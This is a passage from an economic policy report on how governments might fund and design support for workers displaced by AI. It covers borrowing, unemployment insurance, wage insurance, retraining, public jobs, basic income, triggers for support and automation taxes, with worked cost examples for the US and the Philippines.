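A government that expects delayed gains can borrow now and repay when they arrive. If the United States borrowed $150 billion a year at 4 percent interest to support displaced workers, and ended the support after ten years, it would owe about $1.8 trillion. The interest on that debt would be $72 billion a year.

Suppose AI had by then raised output by 5 percent, as it does after a decade in Dynan and colleagues' shared-growth scenario. In today's economy, that would add about $267 billion a year in revenue, enough to repay the debt in about eight years if Congress spent the money on nothing else. Borrowing would have helped displaced workers when they needed it and left repayment to taxpayers richer than those who took on the debt.

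Small output gains would not cover the interest on the debt. A gain of 0.15 percent brings in $8 billion a year, a ninth of the interest. Even a gain of 1.2 percent brings in only $64 billion, slightly less than the interest, so the debt would never shrink without higher taxes or spending cuts. Today's graduates would help pay for these, including some who never got a first office job because of AI. They would be repaying a loan that had mostly supported older and better-paid workers.

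Governments often let the economy outgrow old debt instead of repaying it, which works while GDP grows faster than the interest rate. The CBO assumes that faster productivity growth raises interest rates by about as much, and the Bank of England suspects that borrowing for AI is already pushing them up. A government with debt would therefore fare worst if investors bid up interest rates in expectation of a boom that never came. British debt interest rose from 1.7 percent of GDP in 2019–20 to 3.5 percent in 2025–26, and the OBR estimates that a one-point change in interest rates would raise or lower it by £16 billion a year.

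How long the need lasts matters as much as when the gains arrive. A single wave of displacement ends as people find work or retire, so a government can reasonably spread its cost over many years even if AI never makes the country much richer. If AI displaces another group each year and keeps 3 million people out of work indefinitely, the cost is permanent, and a government should fund it from taxes. Borrowing to pay it would add about 14 points of GDP to the debt over 30 years, before interest.

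Nobody can yet tell whether the gains from AI are delayed or small, so a government could borrow for a fixed period and put the next step into law in advance. For example, it might borrow for five years and then raise a named tax automatically unless output growth had passed a set threshold. Dynan and colleagues suggest similar triggers for starting support, such as unemployment staying above a certain level. A trigger for ending borrowing would be harder to keep, because a later parliament could repeal it when the tax rise came due.

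### Unemployment insurance funds

Unemployment insurance is usually the first public money a displaced American worker receives. Dynan and colleagues describe typical benefits as about half of the former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Paying that in full to 3 million people who had each earned $50,000 would cost $37.5 billion, a quarter of the $150 billion. The payments would stop after six months, even for people who had not found work.

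Each state runs its own unemployment insurance fund and fills it mainly by taxing employers. If the fund runs out, the state can borrow from the federal government, and its employers then pay higher tax until the state has repaid the loan. State governments have to keep their operating budgets close to balance, so unlike the federal government they can't run large deficits for years to support people.

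California, where the evidence of AI layoffs is strongest, has a weak unemployment insurance fund. The fund borrowed about $20 billion during the pandemic, and the state still owed roughly that much at the start of 2025. The state taxed only the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, at no more than 6.2 percent, so an employer paid at most $434 a year per job. A full claim at the maximum benefit of $450 a week cost $11,700, or about 27 years of the highest tax on one job. Such a fund can cope with ordinary turnover but not with a lasting fall in office employment.

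Displacement through reduced hiring barely affects state unemployment insurance funds, because people who have never had a job can't claim. States charge higher rates to employers whose former staff claim more, so a firm pays extra for laying people off but not for hiring fewer. A healthy fund is therefore weak evidence that few people have lost out. If a recession led firms to lay people off instead of just hiring less, claims would rise in every state at once.

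### A poorer country without the new income

The Philippines has a harder problem, because most of the income that replaces its outsourcing jobs would go abroad. The industry earns $40 billion a year, roughly 8 percent of national output. If AI removed a quarter of it, the country would lose $10 billion of export income and 475,000 jobs. The government collects about a sixth of national income, so it would lose around $1.7 billion a year. Supporting each displaced worker at an assumed $3,000 a year would cost another $1.4 billion.

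The total of $3.1 billion is about 0.6 percent of Philippine GDP, a larger share than the United States would spend on the 3 million people in the example above. The Philippines' existing unemployment benefit replaces half of a worker's insured salary for at most two months, so the government would have to create most of the support from nothing. Some displaced workers would find other jobs, which would reduce the cost, but those jobs would probably pay less.

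Borrowing is also riskier for the Philippines. Part of its public debt is in foreign currencies, and call centres earn many of the dollars the country uses to service it. A fall in outsourcing would raise the government's need to borrow while making its debts harder to repay. The government also could not count on AI's later gains to repay the new debt.

The Philippines cannot yet afford cash payments on the scale a rich country could make. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues estimated the cost of paying $1,000 a month to all, half or a tenth of the workforce in each OECD country, and found that the payments would put the most strain on the members with the lowest GDP per person. Most of those countries are still richer than the Philippines, where most people earn well below $1,000 a month.

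## Designing support for displaced workers

Once a government knows roughly what it can spend, it has to decide whom to pay, how much and for how long, what should trigger the payments, and who should fund them. American politicians have offered so many answers this year that Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) called the result "a soup, not a plan". The analyst in the earlier example lost $135,000, of which $45,000 was missed pay while unemployed and $90,000 was lower pay afterwards. Most proposals do much more about the first loss than the second.

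### Who should qualify

A support scheme can cover everyone who loses a job or only people displaced by AI. The narrower scheme costs less, and charging AI companies for it is easier to justify. *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes a narrow scheme.

The closest American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Workers had to petition for help, and officials then investigated whether imports had contributed to the layoffs. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), the programme failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that in places exposed to Chinese competition, households' wage income fell by $549 a year per adult for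 every extra $1,000 of imports per worker. Total government transfers rose by $58, of which only 23 cents came from Trade Adjustment Assistance.

Job losses would be harder to trace to AI than to imports, which leave a customs record. An insurer might buy AI software and cut 100 jobs, 30 because the software does the work and 70 because sales are falling. If support depends on the cause, the 30 would have to show that AI replaced them, using records that only the insurer has. Employers can also exaggerate or hide AI's part in job cuts.

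A government could instead name the occupations that qualify, but it might pick the wrong ones. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that people stop training as radiologists. Radiologists are now in greater demand than ever, so a special subsidy for them would have wasted money. The article concludes that America doesn't need "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders". The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favours helping people who lose a job for any reason.

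The objection to covering everyone who is laid off is the cost, since many soon find similar work. A government can limit that cost by paying according to the size of the loss instead of its cause. Unemployment insurance pays people only while they are out of work, and wage insurance pays them only if their new job pays less than the old one. A programmer replaced by AI would get the same help as one whose employer went bankrupt, so the government would not have to determine which layoffs AI caused.

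Recording which layoffs involve AI is still worthwhile because the figures would show whether a larger problem is developing. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would have the federal government track these layoffs (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). If the records were used only for statistics, errors in them would make the statistics less accurate, but no worker would lose a benefit.

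### Repairing unemployment insurance

Every state already runs unemployment insurance, so it is the quickest way to get money to people. Yet fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive it. Some have used up their weeks of benefits, some left their jobs voluntarily, and gig workers generally aren't covered. Others qualify but never apply, which Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* attributes partly to confusing rules and a complicated application. Higher benefits would do nothing for those who don't apply unless states also made it easier to claim.

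The computer systems that pay unemployment benefits also need replacing. Anthropic's (2026) framework of economic policies for different levels of disruption points out that many states took months to pay emergency extensions during the pandemic and made billions of dollars of improper payments because their systems were outdated. New systems would cost little compared with the benefits and would be useful whether AI displaces a few hundred thousand people or several million.

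For knowledge workers, the weekly cap on benefits is a bigger problem. The analyst earned about $1,730 a week, so California's $450 maximum would replace 26 percent of her or his pay instead of the usual half. Florida pays at most $275 a week, for as little as 12 weeks when unemployment is low, so the analyst would then collect $3,300 in total.

Health insurance can cost a laid-off American more than their entire unemployment benefit. They can usually stay on their employer's health plan if they pay the employer's share of the cost as well as their own. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, or $2,250 a month, according to the health research group KFF, while California's maximum unemployment benefit is $1,950 a month. The economist Edwards (2026) considers health insurance the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme in the United States, ahead of any obstacle related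 to the labour market or the government's ability to run the programme.

#### Why new graduates get nothing

Unemployment insurance excludes people who have never had a job, because they have no wage to replace and no employer has paid the tax on their behalf. That makes sense for insurance, but it leaves out the group that AI appears to have hurt most so far. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about people who have not worked long enough to qualify.

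The usual remedy is a flat payment that doesn't depend on past earnings. Anthropic suggests monthly payments for people who can't find a first job after a period of documented searching. Equitable Growth argues that people entering or returning to the labour market need support while they look for work or retrain. Paying 200,000 graduates a year $300 a week for six months would cost about $1.6 billion, a small sum for a federal government.

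Such a payment would make up little of the lost earnings. The graduate in the earlier example lost $39,000 over ten years by starting on lower pay, and $300 a week for three months comes to $3,900. Many other graduates take a job in a shop within weeks and would receive nothing. Graduates need a first job in which they learn something, so public jobs or wage subsidies for trainees would suit them better than benefits.

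#### What Congress has proposed

On 23 October, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon released the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), with three Democratic co-sponsors including the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer. The bill would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. It would also set minimum levels for the share of wages that benefits replace and for each state's maximum payment, which would help higher earners. The federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits.

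The bill also includes a "jobseeker's allowance" for people outside the ordinary system, including gig workers, and Transition Wages for people who retrain after AI displaces them, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Benefits could last 52 weeks where unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Transition Wages could add up to 26 weeks, and another account Blake cites mentions up to two years of income support during retraining.

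Most of the bill follows the principle of helping everyone who loses a job. The exception is Transition Wages, which would have the same problem of proof as Trade Adjustment Assistance. The bill was unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The best argument against longer benefits is that people will take longer to find work. Research from the Great Recession and the pandemic, which Anthropic cites, found that extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for jobs and helped them keep up essential spending. When benefits ran out, spending dropped sharply. But vacancies were scarce in those periods, so few people could have found work sooner without the longer benefits. Two years of benefits in a strong labour market would probably delay more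 people's return to work.

#### How Denmark does it

Danish workers insure themselves by joining an unemployment fund, often one linked to a union, and the state pays most of the cost. Members who lose their jobs can receive up to 90 percent of their old pay for two years, capped at about 21,000 kroner (a little over $3,000) a month. Because of the cap, a shop assistant would get most of their wage but the analyst would get a little over 40 percent, which is better than in California but still a large drop. New graduates who join a fund soon after finishing their course can claim a reduced benefit for up to a year, even though they have never had a job.

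Denmark also spends more than 1 percent of its GDP on helping unemployed people find work and retrain, compared with about 0.1 percent in the United States. A study of seven European countries by Antoine Bertheau and colleagues found that five years after losing their jobs, workers in Denmark and Sweden were earning about 10 percent less than similar workers who had kept theirs, while those in Italy, Spain and Portugal were earning about 30 percent less. These countries differ in many other ways, so Danish policy can't explain the whole gap. But Denmark shows that a country can combine generous benefits and easy layoffs with fairly small earnings losses.

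The Economist recommended a Danish-style public wage insurance system, according to The Sling, a site about competition policy. The Danish system is generous unemployment insurance rather than wage insurance, because it stops when a person takes a lower-paid job. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes copying another part of the Danish system by having American unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. This would bring workers into contact with unions when membership is at a historic low. The proposal would be a larger political fight than raising the cap on weekly benefits, and unions would first have to build the organisation to run the programmes.

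### Wage insurance

Wage insurance covers part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The American version, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, paid workers aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid less than $50,000 a year. The analyst's new job pays $72,000, so that scheme would have paid nothing.

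*Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) proposed a more generous version for a wave of white-collar job losses that economists then expected from offshoring. It would have covered half the gap for two years, up to $10,000 a year, and cost about $25 per American worker. Under those terms the analyst would receive $8,550 in the first year and $7,650 in the second.

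| Support for the analyst | Amount | Share of the $135,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance, Florida | $3,300 | 2% |
| Unemployment insurance, California | $11,700 | 9% |
| Half of old pay for 26 weeks, no cap | $22,500 | 17% |
| Wage insurance, half the gap for two years | $16,200 | 12% |
| Half pay for 26 weeks, then wage insurance | $38,700 | 29% |
| The same, but with wage insurance for ten years | $67,500 | 50% |

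Even with both improved schemes, the analyst bears 71 percent of the loss. If the analyst's occupation never recovered, the loss would be $405,000 and the schemes would pay $40,500, or 10 percent. Two years of wage insurance therefore protects people best when their losses are temporary. To cover lasting losses, it would have to run much longer, which would make it more like a pension than insurance.

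#### Does it help people find work?

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied the American wage insurance scheme by comparing people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with people who lost them just after. The two groups were otherwise much alike, but only the older one could claim. Eligibility raised the chance of being in work over the next two years by roughly 8 to 17 percentage points. Eligible workers also earned over $18,000 more in total over four years, mainly because they returned to work sooner. The economists concluded that the scheme paid for itself, because the government paid less in unemployment insurance and collected more income tax. Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) drew on the study to argue for a scheme aimed at lower-income workers.

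Wage insurance had less success in Canada and Germany. In a Canadian experiment in the 1990s, officials offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75 percent of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Only about a fifth of them collected a payment, and the offer raised full-time employment by about 4 percentage points. Germany introduced wage insurance for people over 50 in 2003. Few used it, and an evaluation found no clear effect on how quickly older people found jobs.

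The Canadian experiment is the stronger test, because officials assigned the offer at random. But the American result comes from a national scheme that ran for years and covered workers who had lost jobs to a lasting change in the economy, which is closer to what AI might cause. Wage insurance probably gets some people back to work sooner, but a government shouldn't rely on it to pay for itself.

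Helping some people return to work sooner may also make it harder for others to find jobs. In a French trial of job-search help for young graduates, some of those helped took jobs that other jobseekers would have got, mostly where the labour market was weak. Wage insurance could have the same effect if many office workers were competing for few vacancies. Employers could also offer lower pay if they knew the government would cover half the difference between a worker's old and new pay.

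#### Litan's plan and what it might cost

Robert Litan returns to the subject with a broader scheme in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026), which sets out the details and cost of insurance against disruption from AI. Whether such a plan stays affordable depends mostly on how many people claim and for how long.

Wage insurance on the 2005 terms would cost about $3.6 billion a year if, of the 1.1 million or so Americans who lose a job they have held for three years or more each year, two thirds find work, half of those earn less than before, and each of that half receives $10,000 over two years. Adding the 1.5 million people a year implied by Goldman Sachs' forecast raises the cost to about $8.5 billion, or 0.03 percent of GDP. The cost is low because the insurance pays nothing to people who earn as much as before or who never find a job. If AI left many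 people permanently out of work, wage insurance would not help them, and its cost would stay low for that reason.

Wage insurance plans often cover only older workers. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* argues for federal wage insurance because retraining may not replace the income of many mid- and late-career workers. This is sensible for people with little time to recover, but wage insurance can't help graduates looking for their first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

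### Retraining

Politicians of both parties like retraining, and many of the bills in Congress propose it, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). But there is only weak evidence that ordinary government retraining programmes work. In a large American trial in 28 areas, job centres offered some people counselling and funding for training, others counselling alone, and others only basic services. Counselling raised earnings modestly, but the training money added no clear gain within 30 months. Solon and Gramm argue that past efforts to ease people into new jobs did little for them and raised costs for everyone else.

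Training can raise displaced workers' earnings, but the gains may take a few years to appear. Hyman compared applicants for Trade Adjustment Assistance who were assigned to lenient investigators with those assigned to strict ones. Those who got help, mostly training, earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. David Card and colleagues reviewed more than 200 evaluations worldwide and found that training tends to show little benefit in the first year but more after two or three. The American trial may have stopped measuring too soon to detect these gains.

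Programmes that train people for particular employers have the best results. Lawrence Katz and colleagues examined four American trials of such programmes, which screened applicants, taught skills that local employers were short of and helped people into jobs. Participants' earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent, mostly because they moved into better-paying industries.

These training programmes helped low-paid workers move into better-paid jobs, which is a different task from helping a displaced analyst avoid a pay cut. They also chose applicants who seemed likely to succeed, so a government that offered the programmes to everyone should expect smaller gains. One of the most successful trained people for jobs in computer support, which AI may now take over. Training lasts months and AI tools change faster than that, so a programme is safer if an employer has promised a job at the end.

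Gina Raimondo's RAISE US fund uses employers in this way. Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* reports that the fund has $500 million and partners including Bank of America and Anthropic. Divided among the 1.1 million long-serving workers displaced in a typical year, that would be about $450 each. The fund can test which programmes work, but only a government could pay for them at scale.

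A U.S. House bill would give companies a tax credit for 30 percent of the cost of training workers in AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Companies would claim it for training they would have paid for anyway, and people who had already lost their jobs would get nothing from it.

### Public jobs

When there are too few jobs, better-trained applicants mostly compete for the same ones. A government can instead create jobs. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, makes the broader case for keeping people in work. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, he worries that AI might leave people with a marginal place in the workforce as well as disrupt their jobs, and he proposes judging policy by human well-being and dignity. By that standard, replacing lost income is only part of the task. He has long argued for expanding work such as teaching and care, which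 gives dignity both to the people who do it and to those they teach or care for.

Edwards suggests letting people choose public work instead of unemployment benefits. They could, for instance, join a larger AmeriCorps (the federal community service programme) or work as census staff. An article in The American Prospect (2026) calls for a mass employment programme paid for by AI. Osmonbekov reported that in August the Democratic representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a House bill that would tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs in construction, infrastructure and care.

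Such a programme can be large. The Works Progress Administration, set up by Franklin Roosevelt's government in 1935, employed more than 3 million people at its peak, when the US population was well under half of what it is today. Giving jobs to the 3 million people in the earlier budget example would cost $195 billion a year, at $50,000 each in pay plus $15,000 each for health insurance, payroll tax and supervision. Paying them $50,000 each without giving them jobs would cost $150 billion.

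The extra $45 billion may be worth spending. If each person's work is worth $30,000 a year to the people they care for or teach, the country gets $90 billion of services that it would otherwise go without, whereas benefits only move money from one person to another. This matters most when AI's economic gains are small, because the country then needs the output of displaced workers.

Card and colleagues found that public employment programmes did little on average to help people into ordinary jobs later, and sometimes made it harder. Former accountants may not make good carers, and useful projects take time to organise. Public jobs make sense where there are few others, and perhaps for graduates, who would at least gain experience. In a healthy labour market, they are a poor substitute for a normal job search.

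### Universal basic income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everybody, whether or not they work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has shown interest in the idea. Its practical advantage over other designs is that nobody has to prove that they lost a job, that AI was to blame or that they are looking for work.

A universal payment of $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or 10 percent of GDP. Paying $50,000 a year to each of 3 million people who had lost their work would cost $150 billion, less than a twentieth as much, and would give each of them more than four times as much as the universal payment. Targeted support at that level would cost as much as the universal payment only if about 65 million people needed it.

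The burden is smaller than the gross cost because many people would get back what they had paid in extra tax. A flat tax of about 12 percent on all personal income would cover the gross cost. Over the ten and a half years in the example, the analyst would receive $126,000 and pay about $97,000 more in tax, for a net gain of $29,000, or 21 percent of the loss. A colleague who kept the old job throughout would gain almost $13,000.

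In a large American experiment, researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with a group who received $50 a month. Those who got the larger payment were 2 percentage points less likely to be working and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. The effect is modest, but it would somewhat raise the cost of a national scheme. The experiment couldn't test the effect of the taxes needed to pay everyone.

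The case for a universal payment becomes much stronger if work becomes scarce. One reader of The Argument's article objected that unemployment insurance would then leave people with permanently different incomes depending on how their last job had ended. Removing the time limit, the duty to look for work and the need for a previous job, the reader wrote, would amount to reinventing basic income. *Resilient by Design* by Marinescu (2025) proposes one tier of support for people displaced by AI and another for widespread and lasting joblessness. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, would offer longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second would guarantee an income.

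If AI had produced only small economic gains, a country would be raising taxes by a tenth of GDP to give most of the money to people who had lost nothing.

### What should switch support on

Legislators act slowly, and in past recessions Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions of unemployment benefits after job losses had begun. An automatic trigger is a rule, written into law beforehand, that starts or expands support when a statistic crosses a threshold.

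Since 1970, the US Extended Benefits programme has added weeks of unemployment insurance in states where unemployment is high, but Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can act late and unevenly. The standard trigger counts only people who are claiming unemployment insurance, so it barely reacts when firms stop hiring graduates. It also requires the rate to be at least 20 percent higher than in the previous two years, so if AI pushed unemployment up and held it there, the extra weeks would end.

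Anthropic's framework is the most developed attempt to link responses to the level of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance, employer-linked training, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for keeping staff, capital accounts for every citizen |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance with uniform triggers, extra help for badly hit industries, basic payments for people whose benefits have run out or who can't find a first job |
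| Above historical peaks | Income support that lasts years and moves towards one flat rate for everyone; possibly new taxes and a basic income |

At the framework's highest level, a flat rate would gradually replace payments tied to the old salary. After several years, it is hard to defend paying a former lawyer more than a former clerk when neither is likely to get their old job back. According to the framework, some measures designed for a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one because they strengthen the link between income and having a job.

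If AI put another 3 million Americans out of work, unemployment would rise from this spring's 4.4 percent to about 6.2 percent, still below Wyden's 8.5 percent threshold. Reaching that threshold would take about 6.8 million more unemployed people, and reaching 10 percent would take about 9.4 million. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, unemployment reaches only 4.6 percent although the labour share falls by almost four points. A government that waited for these triggers would fail to respond to most plausible cases of displacement.

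The unemployment rate misses many people who have never been hired. Anthropic recommends also watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but keeps unemployment as the main trigger for support. A second trigger could start support for trainees and graduates without waiting for a recession. It could track the share of people aged 22 to 25 who start work in occupations exposed to AI, averaged over a year because monthly figures for such a small group are volatile.

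Anthropic sells the technology, so it has an interest in which policies come first. In its framework, the government funds wage insurance as soon as unemployment is around 5 percent, while levies on AI use are only a possibility in the most extreme case. But the company also supports rules to slow displacement when unemployment is around 10 percent, and says it is willing to pay its fair share. It describes the research fairly, including the discouraging studies of wage insurance and training. The thresholds are its own judgement, and a legislature can reasonably set lower ones.

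The framework is weakest on low growth. Its most extreme level describes mass unemployment alongside record output, and it offers only brief advice for a country with mass unemployment and an inflation or budget crisis. For that case it suggests measures that need no new spending, such as changing regulations, requiring private insurance and moving money within existing budgets. A poorer or heavily indebted country would need a much fuller plan.

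Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will take is no excuse for failing to pass measures that can help workers now. This is a good argument for unemployment insurance, which pays out little if few people lose their jobs, and a weaker one for a new public jobs programme, which costs money to set up even if few do.

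### Who should pay

California's unemployment insurance tax covers only the first $7,000 of pay, so a firm pays the same tax on a part-time receptionist earning $15,000 as on a lawyer earning $200,000. If states taxed more of each salary, they could afford higher caps on benefits, and the extra money would come from the higher-paid jobs whose holders would benefit. The change would also make hiring slightly more expensive, which is a drawback when firms are already replacing people with software.

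Federal money doesn't run out when one state's industries collapse. Wyden would raise some of it with an excise tax on data centre operators. The House jobs bill would charge AI companies 2 percent of the value of the tokens they sell (the small pieces of text that models process) or 3 percent of their revenue, whichever is more. Those rates would increase as unemployment rose above 5 percent.

The link to unemployment would take the most from AI companies in a recession, when their customers were cutting back, and would also collect more from them when other causes had raised unemployment. A tax on sales does have the advantage of raising money even if gains are small. AI that replaces a £40,000 claims handler for £36,000 barely raises anybody's profits, but it still produces £36,000 of sales.

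### What still works if the gains stay small

| Design | Delayed gains | Small gains | Most likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better unemployment insurance | Works; borrowing can pay for it | Works for a single wave of layoffs | Ends long before the loss does; misses people never hired |
| Wage insurance | Works, especially for older workers | Works, because it is cheap | Too few jobs to return to |
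| Employer-linked training | Works where new jobs appear | Works for small numbers | Trains people for tasks AI takes next |
| Public jobs | A useful bridge | Works, if taxpayers fund it for good | Poorly chosen projects that people can't leave |
| Universal basic income | Too expensive until the gains arrive | Needs very large taxes on existing incomes | Spreads money too thinly |
| Support only for AI displacement | Works on paper | Works on paper | Workers can't prove the cause |

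The affordable combination is unemployment insurance at half of a worker's old pay for 26 weeks, without a low cap, followed by two years of wage insurance. If 1.5 million people a year lost as much as the analyst, this would cost about $58 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of GDP, which even a country that AI had hardly made richer could raise. The payments would replace 29 percent of what those workers had lost, leaving them to bear the other $144 billion. Graduates would need separate help through subsidised first jobs.

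A government would need to pay wage insurance for ten years or more to cover most of displaced workers' lost earnings. If AI's economic gains are small, preventing some of the job losses might be cheaper.

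## Deciding whether to tax or slow automation

A government can prevent some job losses by making it more expensive for firms to replace people. The most direct way is an automation tax, a charge on each task or job that a firm moves from a person to a machine. Some supporters want the money for displaced workers. Others think firms automate more than is good for the country and want the tax to stop them. One tax can't fully serve both aims, because a firm that the tax stops from automating doesn't pay it.

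Suppose a government charges the insurer in the earlier example £5,000 a year for replacing its claims handler, who costs £40,000. If AI could do the job for £36,000, the insurer keeps the handler and the government collects nothing. If AI could do it for £20,000, the insurer replaces the handler, pays the charge and still saves £15,000.

The charge blocks only so-so automation, which is the least harmful kind to block. In the £36,000 case, the country gives up at most £4,000 of savings and the handler avoids a £10,000 pay cut. In the £20,000 case, a ban would give up £20,000 a year of savings to protect the same £10,000 of pay. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) makes a similar point about the whole economy, that automating tasks that are only just worth automating adds little to productivity but still displaces people.

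The table applies three taxes to the earlier American example, in which AI takes over tasks worth 3 percent of national income, or about $960 billion a year. It assumes that firms keep the whole saving as profit and that AI companies receive everything firms spend on the automated tasks.

| Tax | AI is 5% cheaper than people | AI is 40% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 21% tax on firms' savings | $10 billion; jobs go | $81 billion; jobs go |
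| 3% tax on AI sales | $27 billion; jobs go | $17 billion; jobs go |
| Charge per task, 10% of what the person cost | Nothing; jobs stay | $96 billion; jobs go |

The 3 percent rate on AI spending comes from the House jobs bill. That tax raises more when AI is barely cheaper than people, because firms then spend more on AI. None of the three options would raise the $150 billion a year needed to support 3 million displaced workers. If the gains from AI are small, the charge per task helps workers most, but it reduces output by $48 billion, or 0.15 percent of GDP.

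### Why firms might automate too much for their own good

In March 2026 Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University published a model in which excessive automation hurts owners as well as workers. Each firm keeps all the money it saves by replacing a worker, but when that worker spends less, other firms lose most of the sales.

Suppose seven firms sell in the same market, and each task costs £100 when a person does it and £30 when AI does. A firm that replaces the person with AI saves £70. The person recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, which leaves them £70 poorer. They would have spent half of that £70 on the seven firms' products, so the firms lose £35 in sales. They share this loss equally, so the firm that automated loses £5 and its six rivals lose £30 between them.

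Installing AI also costs money, from almost nothing for the easiest task to £100 for the hardest. A firm keeps automating until the next task would cost £65 to convert, which is the £70 saving minus its own £5 of lost sales. It therefore automates 65 percent of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count all £35 of lost sales and stop at 35 percent. The general rule is:

*excess automation = spending lost per task × (1 − 1 ÷ number of firms) ÷ range of installation costs*

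The range is the difference in installation cost between the hardest task and the easiest, here £100. The excess is £35 × 6/7 ÷ £100, or 30 percent of tasks. Apart from the currency, these values come from one of Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations. With a very large number of firms, each ignores nearly all the sales it destroys and automates 70 percent of its tasks, twice the jointly best rate. Lost sales and installation costs then use up the entire saving, so the owners are no richer than if nobody had automated. The workers are poorer.

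A firm that held back from automating on its own would still lose sales when its rivals laid people off. An agreement among the firms to hold back wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it.

A tax on profits takes the same share however much a firm automates, so automating 65 percent of tasks is still the most profitable choice. A basic income raises every firm's sales, but people receive it whether or not a particular firm lays anyone off, so the firm gains just as much from the next layoff. A charge of £30 per automated task reduces that gain, so each firm stops at 35 percent. The government could pay the proceeds to displaced workers, whose extra spending would reduce the charge needed.

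Wage insurance and severance pay also narrow the gap, because displaced workers then cut their spending by less. If these workers recovered all their lost income, the excess would disappear without any tax on automation.

Suan Dusit University's *Paper Review* (2026) describes a June version of Falk and Tsoukalas's paper that treats the tax as suited to the transition rather than permanent. Once AI can do most work far more cheaply than people, they expect even a government that puts workers first to favour full automation and replace wages with a basic income funded from profits.

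### Whether the lost spending comes back

Owners spend some of the money that workers lose. In the example, there would be no excess if owners spent half of each £70 saving on the industry's products, because that would replace the £35 of lost sales. If AI cost £90 instead of £30, owners would save only £10 a task, which couldn't replace those sales even if they spent all of it.

That seems to make the argument strongest for so-so automation, but in the model, the £90 that firms pay for AI never returns as spending. In practice, an AI company pays its staff, chipmakers and electricity suppliers, and they buy things too. This omission matters most when nearly all of the old wage goes to the AI supplier. If a country imports its AI, much of the money does leave, so the argument fits the Philippines better than the United States.

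The bigger objection to taxing or slowing automation is that a central bank can respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf test this in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026), using a model where workers spend everything they earn and owners save more of their income as they get richer. In their example, automation moves 3 percent of national income from workers to owners and raises what the economy could produce by 10 percent. If the central bank holds inflation-adjusted interest rates steady, people buy less and output ends up about 7 percent lower than before. If it manages to keep everyone in work, output eventually rises by 10 percent, and workers consume more than before automation.

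Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles to the better result. At first, firms need fewer workers, so keeping everyone employed requires wages to fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut wages outright, so prices have to rise instead. So-so automation makes this worse because it barely raises productivity and so does little to hold prices down. Later, weak consumer spending may require interest rates below zero, which central banks have little ability to set. They recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which reduce firms' costs and raise workers' incomes.

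Falk and Tsoukalas suggest testing their theory by checking whether profits fall in industries that lay off large numbers of people. American corporate profits have instead risen quickly, and there have been few layoffs. The two economists accept that displacement hasn't reached the scale their model describes. For now, the demand argument supports having a measure ready for a deep recession in which interest rates are already near zero, but it only weakly supports a permanent automation tax.

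### Temporary taxes that buy workers time

A government might also slow automation to give people time to change occupation. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, estimate that Americans in routine jobs exposed to automation moved to other work at a rate of only 2.7 percent a year after 1985. At that rate, half of them would still have been in those jobs about 26 years later. In their model, the best policy was to tax automation technology at 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995 and then phase the tax out. This would have turned the exposed workers' welfare loss of 1 to 3 percent into no change or a gain of up to 1 percent.

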